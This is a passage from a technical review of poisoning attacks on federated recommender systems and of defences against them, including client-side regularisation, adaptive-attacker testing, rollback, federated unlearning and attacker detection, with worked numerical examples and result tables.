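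The task also increases the number of honest gradients for rare items. An average MovieLens-1M client with 166 films draws about 2,490 samples, with repeats, from the films its user hasn't seen, and these cover about half of them. (This figure is calculated from the dataset's averages, not reported in the paper.) The extra rows help hide which films the user chose, but they make a compact upload several times larger. On Gowalla, a sparser dataset of location check-ins, the same calculation shows that the samples cover only 2% of unvisited places.

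### The uniformity score and the clustering test

UNION's server gives each client a score for how its gradient would change the item table. It applies that client's gradient alone to a copy of the table, picks *T* = 500 random items, and averages the squared distances between all pairs:

$$d_i = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<k}\lVert \mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_k \rVert^2$$

For example, three items at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) have pairwise squared distances of 4, 4 and 8, which average 5.33. An honest gradient that moves the last two items to (2.1, 0) and (0, 2.1) raises the average to 5.88. A false gradient that moves the three to (0.1, 0.1), (1.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.8) lowers it to 3.85.

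The server must then decide whether the scores form one group or two. It can't simply split them every time, because most rounds of 50 clients have no attacker when 1% of users are malicious. It uses a method called the gap statistic:

1. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It measures their spread around a single centre, then around two centres that it finds with k-means clustering.
3. It does the same for 50 sets of evenly scattered random numbers.
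4. If a second centre reduces the spread of the real scores by clearly more than it does for the random numbers, the server discards the smaller group. Otherwise it keeps every gradient.

Suppose ten clients take part and, after rescaling, nine scores lie evenly between 0.9 and 1 while one is 0. A second centre reduces the spread from 0.82 to 0.009, a factor of nearly 90. For ten random numbers, the factor is usually about four or five, so the server discards the lone client, even if it is an honest user with a strange history.

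After this filter, the server applies clipping or Multi-Krum to the remaining gradients.

### How well UNION works

The next table shows HR@5 for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M with 5% malicious clients. LIE and Fang are older attacks that alter the average honest gradient. The model scored 0.0355 without any attack or defence.

| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum and UNION | Clipping and UNION |
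|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | 0.0320 | 0.0344 | 0.0349 |
| LIE | 0.0315 | 0.0345 | 0.0346 |
| Fang | 0.0279 | 0.0345 | 0.0346 |
| ClusterAttack | 0.0195 | 0.0329 | 0.0335 |

Clipping with UNION recovered about 88% of the accuracy lost to ClusterAttack. The remaining gap is 0.002, which corresponds to about 12 of the 6,040 users.

The clients' extra task appears essential to the filter. In Yu and colleagues' plots, honest and malicious clients had similar scores without the task, but the scores fell into two well-separated groups with it.

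Attackers can read the new loss function in the app, so Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains on it to look honest while clustering the items. With 1% malicious clients, clipping and UNION held HR@5 at 0.0345 against the ordinary ClusterAttack and at 0.0357 against this version. The adapted attack was weaker because the loss spreads items out, which undoes the clustering. The 0.0357 is also slightly above the clean model's score, which suggests that the extra task barely reduces average accuracy.

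This result may not hold for attackers with other aims. The score measures how far apart the items are but does not measure whether each one is in the right place. If two items swapped embeddings, the average distance over the whole table would stay the same, but users would get the wrong recommendations.

A targeted attack is even less visible. If it moves one film on MovieLens-1M, that film has a 13% chance of being among the 500 sampled items. Even then, the attack affects only 499 of 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%. UNION could still weaken such an attack through its training task or the clipping that follows, but Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

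### Training against PIECK

Zhang and colleagues designed their defence against PIECK, a targeted attack that needs no prior knowledge of users or item popularity. A malicious client compares successive versions of the model and identifies popular items as those whose embeddings change most between rounds. The PIECK-IPE version then makes the target item's embedding resemble those of popular items. PIECK-UEA instead uses popular items' embeddings as stand-ins for the hidden user embeddings, since training gives the two similar distributions.

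The defence makes both kinds of imitation less useful. Each honest client finds the popular items in the same way as the attacker, then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}^{def} = \mathcal{L} - \beta\,Re_1 - \gamma\,Re_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, and β and γ set the strength of two regularisation terms:

- *Re*₁ is the average cosine similarity between the popular items and the other items in the client's data. The minus sign means that training increases it. If unpopular items already resemble popular ones, an attacker gains less by making the target resemble them too.
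- *Re*₂ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the popular items' embeddings and the user's own. Training increases this as well, so popular items become poor stand-ins for users.

Both terms give the most weight to the most popular items. The server doesn't filter anything.

The next table compares this defence with six server-side rules against PIECK-UEA, on MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious clients.

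| Defence | ER@10, matrix factorisation | HR@10, matrix factorisation | ER@10, neural model | HR@10, neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 57.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
| Clipping | 0.1% | 55.3% | 100% | 45.2% |
| Median | 0.0% | 54.9% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Krum | 0.0% | 51.3% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.5% | 55.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 59.2% | 55.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
| Bulyan | 79.0% | 55.3% | 100% | 44.6% |
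| Client regularisation | 0.0% | 55.9% | 0.0% | 43.7% |

On matrix factorisation, clipping and the median already stop the attack without new client software. Client regularisation is valuable on the neural model, where all six server-side rules failed completely but regularisation cut exposure under the PIECK-IPE and A-hum attacks from 100% to zero.

The defence is weaker on longer lists and with other training losses. With matrix factorisation, PIECK-IPE still put its target in the top 20 for 7.0% of users, compared with 0.5% without an attack. When clients trained with BPR, a loss that compares a chosen item with an unchosen one, HR@10 under PIECK-UEA was 53.5% with the defence, compared with 57.3% for the clean model. The difference doesn't measure exactly how much the defence lowers accuracy, because it also includes the effect of the attack, and with 943 users it could be due to chance.

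The two terms also don't work quite as the paper explains. Zhang and colleagues designed *Re*₁ to stop PIECK-IPE and *Re*₂ to stop PIECK-UEA. With *Re*₁ alone, PIECK-UEA's exposure fell to zero but PIECK-IPE's stayed at 26%. With *Re*₂ alone, PIECK-UEA still reached 69% of users. The two terms worked well together, but it is less certain why.

The defence takes some time to set up on each device. With the paper's settings, a client must take part in three rounds before it has a list of popular items. If a service has a million clients and selects 1,000 per round, that takes about 3,000 rounds on average. In the researchers' tests on MovieLens-1M, the extra training added 0.47 seconds per round for matrix factorisation and 1.13 seconds for the neural model, but the tests don't show how long it would take on an old phone.

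### Keeping popular and unpopular items apart

The robust contrastive recommender of Yuan and colleagues moves embeddings in the opposite direction to *Re*₁. They first used contrastive learning to improve recommendations from sparse data, whereas UNION uses it for security. Unexpectedly, it made targeted attacks more effective. They attribute this to the more even spread of embeddings, which makes it easier for an attacker to move a target close to popular items. Their defended version, rCL4FedRec, counters this with the earlier term that keeps popular and unpopular items apart.

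In the preprint, *Robust Federated Contrastive Recommender System against Model Poisoning Attack* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the server generates synthetic users. These presumably give a device other users to contrast with its own without anyone sharing a private embedding. Clients train on the contrastive task and the popularity term alongside their usual loss. Yuan and colleagues report that the combination improved accuracy and robustness on four datasets.

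The overhead is probably modest. If the server sent 100 synthetic users, each represented by 32 numbers, it would add 13 KB to the 474 KB item table for MovieLens-1M. The popularity term may be harder to handle, because someone has to estimate how popular each item is. If the server sends those estimates to clients, it also gives attackers the information that PipAttack needs.

These findings cast doubt on using UNION by itself. A defence that spreads items evenly to stop an untargeted attack could make it easier for an attacker to promote an item. The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is harder to resolve, since one defence pulls popular and unpopular items together and the other pushes them apart. Both could work against the attacks they were tested on, one by making popular items less distinctive and the other by making them harder to reach. Testing both defences against the same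 attacks would show whether one is better or whether each only disrupts a particular attack.

### How each method fits the protocol

| Question | 2020 gradient filter | EnCAgg | UNION | PIECK defence | rCL4FedRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the server read only gradients? | No, it also needs Adam's averages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do honest clients train as before? | Only if they already run Adam | Yes | No | No | No |
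| Do the messages stay the same? | No, three tables instead of one | Yes | Yes, but with more non-zero rows | Yes | Probably not, because of the synthetic users |
| Can it run without clean references? | Yes | No, it needs known honest clients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it suit random sampling? | Yes | Only if known honest clients join every round | Yes | Partly, because clients need three rounds to prepare | Probably |
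| Does it work on all model types? | Probably, but tested on one | Unclear for sparse item tables | Probably, since it uses only item embeddings | Tested on matrix factorisation and a neural model | Designed for most existing systems |
| Can the server afford it? | Yes for small rounds | Yes for small rounds | Yes | Yes, it adds no server work | Probably |

None of the five meets every requirement. EnCAgg comes close for a company that can place its own employees' devices in every round. Those devices only need to take part normally, which is easier than building a representative clean dataset. But the server accepts only gradients within a certain distance of the employees' gradients, so users who differ greatly from the staff could lose influence.

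### Whether clients should help

The main argument for changing client training is that it can make honest and malicious uploads distinguishable when they otherwise would not be. In the tests of UNION, the two groups' scores overlapped, so no threshold could separate them until honest clients trained on the extra task. Similarly, the PIECK attack defeated six server-side rules on a neural model but failed when honest clients changed their loss.

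Client-side training can also work with secure aggregation. The PIECK defence doesn't require the server to see individual gradients, so the server could receive only their sum. UNION's filter would not work under secure aggregation, but its training task would still push clustered items apart. Because the server could not clip individual uploads, the PIECK defence would have to rely on attackers choosing ineffective directions for their gradients, or on proofs that each upload's norm is within a limit, such as those in RoFL.

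The first argument against relying on clients is that deployment is slow, since it may take months for most users to update an app, and some old devices never will. With UNION, the server could discard honest users during the transition. Suppose 15 of 50 clients in a round run the old app and 35 run the new one. The old clients' gradients lack the extra task, so their scores may resemble an attacker's, and the server would then discard 15 honest users. If 35 clients run the old app, the server could discard the 15 updated clients and keep the attackers. An operator would have to leave the filter off until nearly everyone had updated. The PIECK defence is safer to roll out because its server never discards anyone, although it gives weaker protection while few clients run it.

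New client software also exposes the defence to attackers, who can read the loss function and test an attack on their own devices before using it. A client-side defence therefore has to work even when attackers know its details, and the test of UNION against an informed attacker suggests that it can. A server's rule and settings are easier to keep private and to change after an attack.

These defences don't need every client to run the new training task. They are designed on the assumption that malicious clients will ignore it, and most honest users run whatever the app contains. Honest devices that skip the task to save battery power or can't finish it in time are a harder problem. UNION may exclude them, and under the PIECK defence they leave the model slightly less protected.

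A training term can also reduce accuracy for every honest client in every round, even when nobody attacks, whereas EnCAgg and UNION's server filter can accept every gradient in a round that looks normal. The term's strength has to suit users with very different histories. Operators of a matrix factorisation system have little reason to add such a term when clipping already stops the targeted attacks they face. Changing the client software may be worthwhile for a neural recommender that server-side rules can't protect.

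## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and repair after an attack

Most published tests evaluate a new defence against attacks designed for undefended systems. Real attackers can change their method when it stops working, so these tests only measure protection against attackers who do not adapt.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Suppose 100 clients each send a gradient for one number in an item's embedding. The server discards any value more than 2 away from the median and averages the rest. Five of the clients are malicious, and the other 95 send values that average 0. If the attackers each send 50, the server discards all five values and the defence looks perfect. If they each send 1.9, the server keeps them and the average becomes 0.095. With a learning rate of 1, that moves the number by 9.5 over 100 rounds, unless the honest clients' gradients begin to counteract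 the change.

Let 𝒯 be the attacks an experimenter tries and 𝒜 all the attacks open to someone with the same accounts and knowledge. For a defence *D*,

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{T}} ER@K(D, a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} ER@K(D, a)$$

An experiment measures the left side, but only the right side limits a real attacker. Adding more old attacks to the test closes the gap only if one of those attacks happens to work well against the defence's rule.

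*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that many defences said to assume nothing about the attack implicitly rely on a restricted kind of attacker. Proofs do not solve this problem, because the guarantees for Krum, Bulyan and the coordinate-wise rules hold under idealised assumptions, as Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues note in *SpectralKrum* (2025).

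### What a fair test includes

In a fair test, the attacker knows the server's rule and its settings. Operators can keep these secret, but attackers receive the shared model whenever the server selects one of their accounts. They can therefore see whether the target's embedding has moved and change the attack if it hasn't.

The test should also include false gradients of ordinary length. Many of these can get past a recommender's filter, because a filter that keeps unusual honest users has to accept a wide range of gradients.

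Testing a defence at a single share of malicious clients shows little about how many it can withstand. Mixed-RFA stopped three malicious accounts on MovieLens-1M but not twelve. Experimenters should keep adding attackers until the defence fails and report the share at which it does. On MovieLens-1M, 1% of clients is 60 accounts, which would cost about $16 to verify at the US price, so stopping the test at 0.1% leaves out attacks that almost anyone could afford.

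Runs also need to be long, because a defence may slow an attack without stopping it. The original HiCS curves, for example, end about 12 epochs after the attack begins. The highest exposure during the run matters as much as the final value, because users see recommendations throughout training.

### The subgroup attack

The experimenter also has to check the users whom the attack targets. In the subgroup attack by Yan and colleagues, the attacker promotes an item only to people who have interacted with every item in a small set that the attacker chooses. To reach older people, for example, the attacker might choose medications and walking canes.

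The attacker doesn't know who is in the group. Its clients simulate users inside and outside it, then send gradients that promote the target to those inside and demote it for those outside. The experiments trained a small neural model for 30 epochs, with 0.1% malicious clients on MovieLens-1M and 0.2% on MovieLens-100K and Steam.

The table compares the subgroup attack with two older attacks when the server has no defence. The last column is an estimate that assumes groups of 188 users on MovieLens-1M and 61 on Steam, the sizes that best fit the published percentages.

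| Dataset | Attack | ER@5, chosen group | ER@5, other users | ER@5, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | A-hum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MovieLens-1M | PSMU | 100% | 32.0% | 34% |
| MovieLens-1M | Subgroup attack | 100% | 3.8% | 7% |
| Steam | A-hum | 100% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Steam | PSMU | 1.6% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Steam | Subgroup attack | 100% | 6.3% | 8% |

On MovieLens-1M, the subgroup attack reached every user it targeted, but its average over all users was only about 7%, which makes it look far weaker than PSMU.

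Average exposure can also make a useless defence look effective. If a defence removed the target item from the lists of everyone outside the chosen group but left the group's own lists unchanged, average exposure on MovieLens-1M would fall from about 7% to 3%. The defence would appear to have stopped more than half of the attack, although every intended victim would still see the item.

Experimenters can avoid this if they group test users by history and report the highest exposure in any group. They have to compare each group's exposure with its exposure under a clean model, since a niche product should be common in the lists of people who like that niche. Very small groups are unreliable, because one user in a group of 20 changes the result by five percentage points.

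The attack is less selective over longer lists. In the top ten, it also reached 12% of other users on MovieLens-1M, 38% on MovieLens-100K and 58% on Steam. An operator who checked the top ten on Steam would have a good chance of noticing it.

### How defences did against it

The median was the most effective of the standard rules. On both MovieLens datasets, it cut exposure in the chosen group to zero at the default shares of malicious clients, but it also lowered accuracy. On MovieLens-100K, HR@10 under attack fell from 8.17% to 6.89%, which could be due to chance with only 943 users. The one-point loss on MovieLens-1M is slightly too large to be explained by chance.

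The median stopped providing this protection once 1% of clients were malicious, and on Steam it had already failed at 0.2%.

Bulyan made the attack worse on Steam. Without a defence, the target item appeared in the top ten for 58% of users outside the chosen group, but with Bulyan it appeared for all of them. The attack is then no longer hidden, but the item is on every user's list.

The subgroup attack succeeded even though Yan and colleagues did not design it with any of these rules in mind. An attacker who knew the server's rule and adapted to it could probably do more.

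### Optimised attacks on clipping and filtering

General federated learning has stronger tests of this kind. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attack four newer defences that had held up against an advanced earlier attack:

- **Centred clipping** limits the length of each gradient. One version first averages gradients in small random groups.
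- **FLAME** clips every gradient to the median length, then groups the gradients by direction and keeps the largest group.
- **MDAM** has clients send a running average of their gradients. The server keeps the *n* − *f* averages that lie closest together.
- **FLDetector** predicts each client's next update from past ones and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction.

All four defences act on some measurable difference between honest and false gradients, such as length, angle or distance. The researchers therefore optimise the attack to do as much damage as possible while keeping the false gradients within the range of honest ones on that measure. They report that this broke all four.

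FLDetector and centred clipping both failed against attackers who knew neither the server's rule nor the honest gradients. Against FLDetector, the attackers used their own clean data to estimate what honest gradients look like.

Yang and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack based on the earlier method against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, and it failed completely. All three defences would have seemed secure if this had been the only test. The attacks that succeeded were targeted, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much a defence's apparent security can depend on the attack used to test it.

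In these experiments, attackers could control up to half of the clients, and the models were not recommenders, so the percentages would not carry over. The weakness probably does. UNION's filter even separates clients as FLDetector does, with k-means and the gap statistic, though it applies them to a different score.

### Work from 2026

Newer attacks need even less information. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) study malicious clients that never communicate with each other and don't know the server's defence. Each client watches how the shared model changes between rounds to estimate how large a false update it can send. The attack got past eight defences on six datasets. A trusted root dataset at the server helped, but Mouri and colleagues object that storing such data conflicts with the purpose of federated learning.

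They avoid coordination because earlier attacks on classifiers typically needed about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. That reason is weaker for recommenders, where a few fake accounts on one machine can be enough. Keeping the rule secret did not protect the server, which is the more relevant result.

*Poisoning with a Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hide existing attacks by confining the false values to a small part of the model. The hidden attacks got past eight defences and more than doubled the error rate on average. A targeted attack on a recommender is often confined this way from the start, because it mainly needs to change one row of the item table. A filter that compares whole uploads may detect very little of such an attack.

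Defences have made some progress too. EnCAgg withstood Min-Max, an attack that keeps its gradients close to honest ones. However, Min-Max is a general attack that doesn't exploit EnCAgg's clustering.

### Recommender defences without an adaptive test

Of the defences designed for recommenders, only UNION appears to have been tested against an attacker who adapted to it, and it remained effective against that untargeted attack. The table lists the main attacks used in published tests of the others.

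| Defence | Attacks in published tests | What an adaptive test would add |
|---|---|---|
| HiCS | PSMU, A-hum, PoisonFRS, FedRecAttack | An attacker who knows how the server releases and shortens rows |
| Mixed-RFA | DARTS and two older attacks | An attacker who exploits the share of the plain average |
| EnCAgg | UA-FedRec, Min-Max and others | An attacker who imitates the known honest clients |
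| PIECK client regularisation | Both versions of PIECK, A-hum and others | An attacker who has read the new training loss |
| 2020 gradient filter | Reversed gradients | An attacker who knows that the server recovers gradients |

HiCS most needs testing against an adaptive attack, because Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust PSMU, their main test attack, to the defence. Attackers' uploads partly determine which rows the server releases and the average length to which it cuts them. An attack that took both into account might do better than PSMU.

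Zhang and colleagues tested the median, Krum and clipping in recommenders against well-informed attackers, giving some versions of their sparse-aggregation attack access to every honest gradient. The attack cancels honest training but is not optimised against any one rule, so even these results may overstate how well the defences protect.

### Rolling back and retraining

Since no defence has passed every test, an operator also needs a way to repair a model that false gradients have already changed.

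The simplest repair is to roll back to a copy of **V** and Θ saved before the attack. Copies take little space. The MovieLens-1M item table is 0.47 MB, so storing it after each of 6,000 rounds would take 2.8 GB. Weekly copies would be enough for many services.

A rollback also discards every update honest clients have made to the shared model since that copy was saved. The user embeddings stay on the devices and have kept changing, so they no longer match the restored item table. Recommendations may be poor until the devices adapt or restore old copies of their own. The operator also needs to know when the attack began, which is difficult to determine if the malicious clients trained normally at first.

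A much smaller repair may be enough after a targeted attack. If the operator can identify the promoted item, it can restore only that item's row of the table. In the example with items A and B, the server would reset B to (−1.1, −1.1), and the honest clients would continue lowering its score as they did before the attack. This does not require finding the attackers, and one row of 32 numbers takes 128 bytes. But the method appears to be untested, and it would not repair poisoned neural network weights or help against an untargeted attack that has changed thousands of items.

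Retraining from scratch without the malicious clients removes their influence most completely, but it also takes the most work because honest devices have to repeat all their training. With 1,000 clients per round, 6,000 rounds means six million training sessions on people's phones, and some of those people will have left the service. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing*, consider full retraining impractical for real systems.

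### Federated unlearning

Federated unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with less work, by using stored updates to remove chosen clients' past contributions from the model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that people who leave a service can have their influence deleted, but an operator could also use it on attackers.

Subtracting the false gradients isn't enough to repair the model, because they also changed the honest gradients that came later. In the example with items A and B, client 3 attacked in the first round and sent nothing in the second. B's embedding has the same value in both coordinates, so the table follows only one.

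| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the attack | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| Without the attack | −1.35 | −1.56 |
| With client 3's gradient subtracted after round 2 | – | −2.19 |

Subtraction pushes B's score too low. In round 2, the honest clients sent gradients of 0.84 to bring down B's inflated score. Without the attack, they would have sent only 0.21. The stored honest gradients therefore need correcting as well, which is called calibration.

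Qu and colleagues describe how FRU, a 2023 method for recommenders, does this:

1. During training, each client stores its own past gradients. To save space, it keeps only the most important ones.
2. When the server receives a request to remove a client, it leaves that client out of the reconstruction.
3. The remaining clients calibrate their stored gradients and use them to rebuild the model.

In the example, perfect calibration would replace the stored 0.84 with 0.21 and give exactly −1.56. But recomputing every gradient this way would amount to retraining. Unlearning saves time only by reusing stored information, which can introduce some error.

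Two later methods change what is stored. CUFRU uses a "gradient transfer station" to combine old gradients with new ones from the remaining clients. CFRU samples the gradients to reduce storage further.

### What the stored gradients cost

On MovieLens-1M, an average client's non-zero gradient rows take up 85 KB per round, at 32 numbers per row. A phone that takes part in 200 rounds would store 17 MB, or 1.7 MB if it kept a tenth of the rows. If the server stored the gradients instead, it would need 510 GB for 1,000 clients per round over 6,000 rounds, about a million times the size of the item table.

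Storing gradients on the server also creates a privacy risk, since a leak could expose years of people's choices. With secure aggregation, the server never has individual users' gradients to store. Storing them on users' devices avoids both problems, but the gradients are lost when people delete the app or replace their phones.

Qu and colleagues propose FedShare to avoid storing gradients. Its server keeps only a few old copies of the item table and trains the model to move away from what it learned from the deleted data. They report good recommendations after unlearning and say that FedShare uses much less storage than existing methods.

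FedShare removes the effect of interactions that a user once shared with the server, and it needs those interactions to determine what to remove. It isn't designed to repair gradient poisoning, where an attacker's false gradient may not come from any interactions.

### Finding the attackers first

Unlearning requests normally come from the person who wants to be forgotten, so the server knows whose contributions to remove. After an attack, the server has to work out which clients were malicious, and the accuracy of that list limits how well the repair can work.

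The server's list of malicious clients has to be almost complete. Suppose 60 clients on MovieLens-1M are malicious and the server identifies 57 of them. The remaining three are enough for PSMU to put its target item on every user's recommendation list in an undefended neural model. They would also help to rebuild the model in FRU, where they could submit false gradients again.

False positives harm honest users. If six of about 6,000 clients are malicious, a detector that finds all six but also flags 1% of honest clients removes about 60 honest clients, which is more than 90% of all the clients it removes.

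The operator may not notice that an attack has happened. Users' devices compute their own recommendation lists, so the operator can't see when an item suddenly appears across them. The subgroup attack is hard to detect even from an item's average exposure across users. One inexpensive check would be to run test accounts with many different histories and watch for items that rise quickly in any account's recommendations.

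### Joining detection with recovery

Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy combine the two tasks in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026). Their framework, Fed-ADR, includes an attack in which a central controller knows the server's defence and adjusts each malicious client's update to get past it. The server responds in three steps:

1. It stores every client's updates and checks whether each new one is consistent with that client's recent history.
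2. It excludes clients whose updates are inconsistent.
3. It estimates what the clean updates would have been in the affected rounds and rebuilds the model from them.

On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 92.6% to 9.2%, even though the server was running MUD-HoG, an earlier defence that also uses clients' histories. Detection and recovery brought accuracy back to about 90%, using at most a twentieth of the computation that retraining would need.

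This is a good result for an image classifier, but a recommender is harder to repair. When the server samples clients at random, it has little history for most of them. Honest clients also sample different unchosen items each time, so their updates vary even when their tastes stay the same. If a client has sent false gradients since it joined, the server has no honest history to compare them with.

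Like Fed-ADR's detector, FLDetector looks for clients that depart from their own history. The optimised attacks of 2024 defeated FLDetector even though the attackers did not know the server was using it. Fed-ADR's detector therefore needs testing against attacks designed by other researchers.

Accuracy alone would also be a poor measure of repair in a recommender, because a model could be as accurate as before while still promoting the attacker's item. The test also has to measure how often that item is recommended to each group of users.

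Shaaban and colleagues point out that new malicious clients can join after a restart and compromise the model again. A repaired recommender therefore needs a better defence before it goes back into service.
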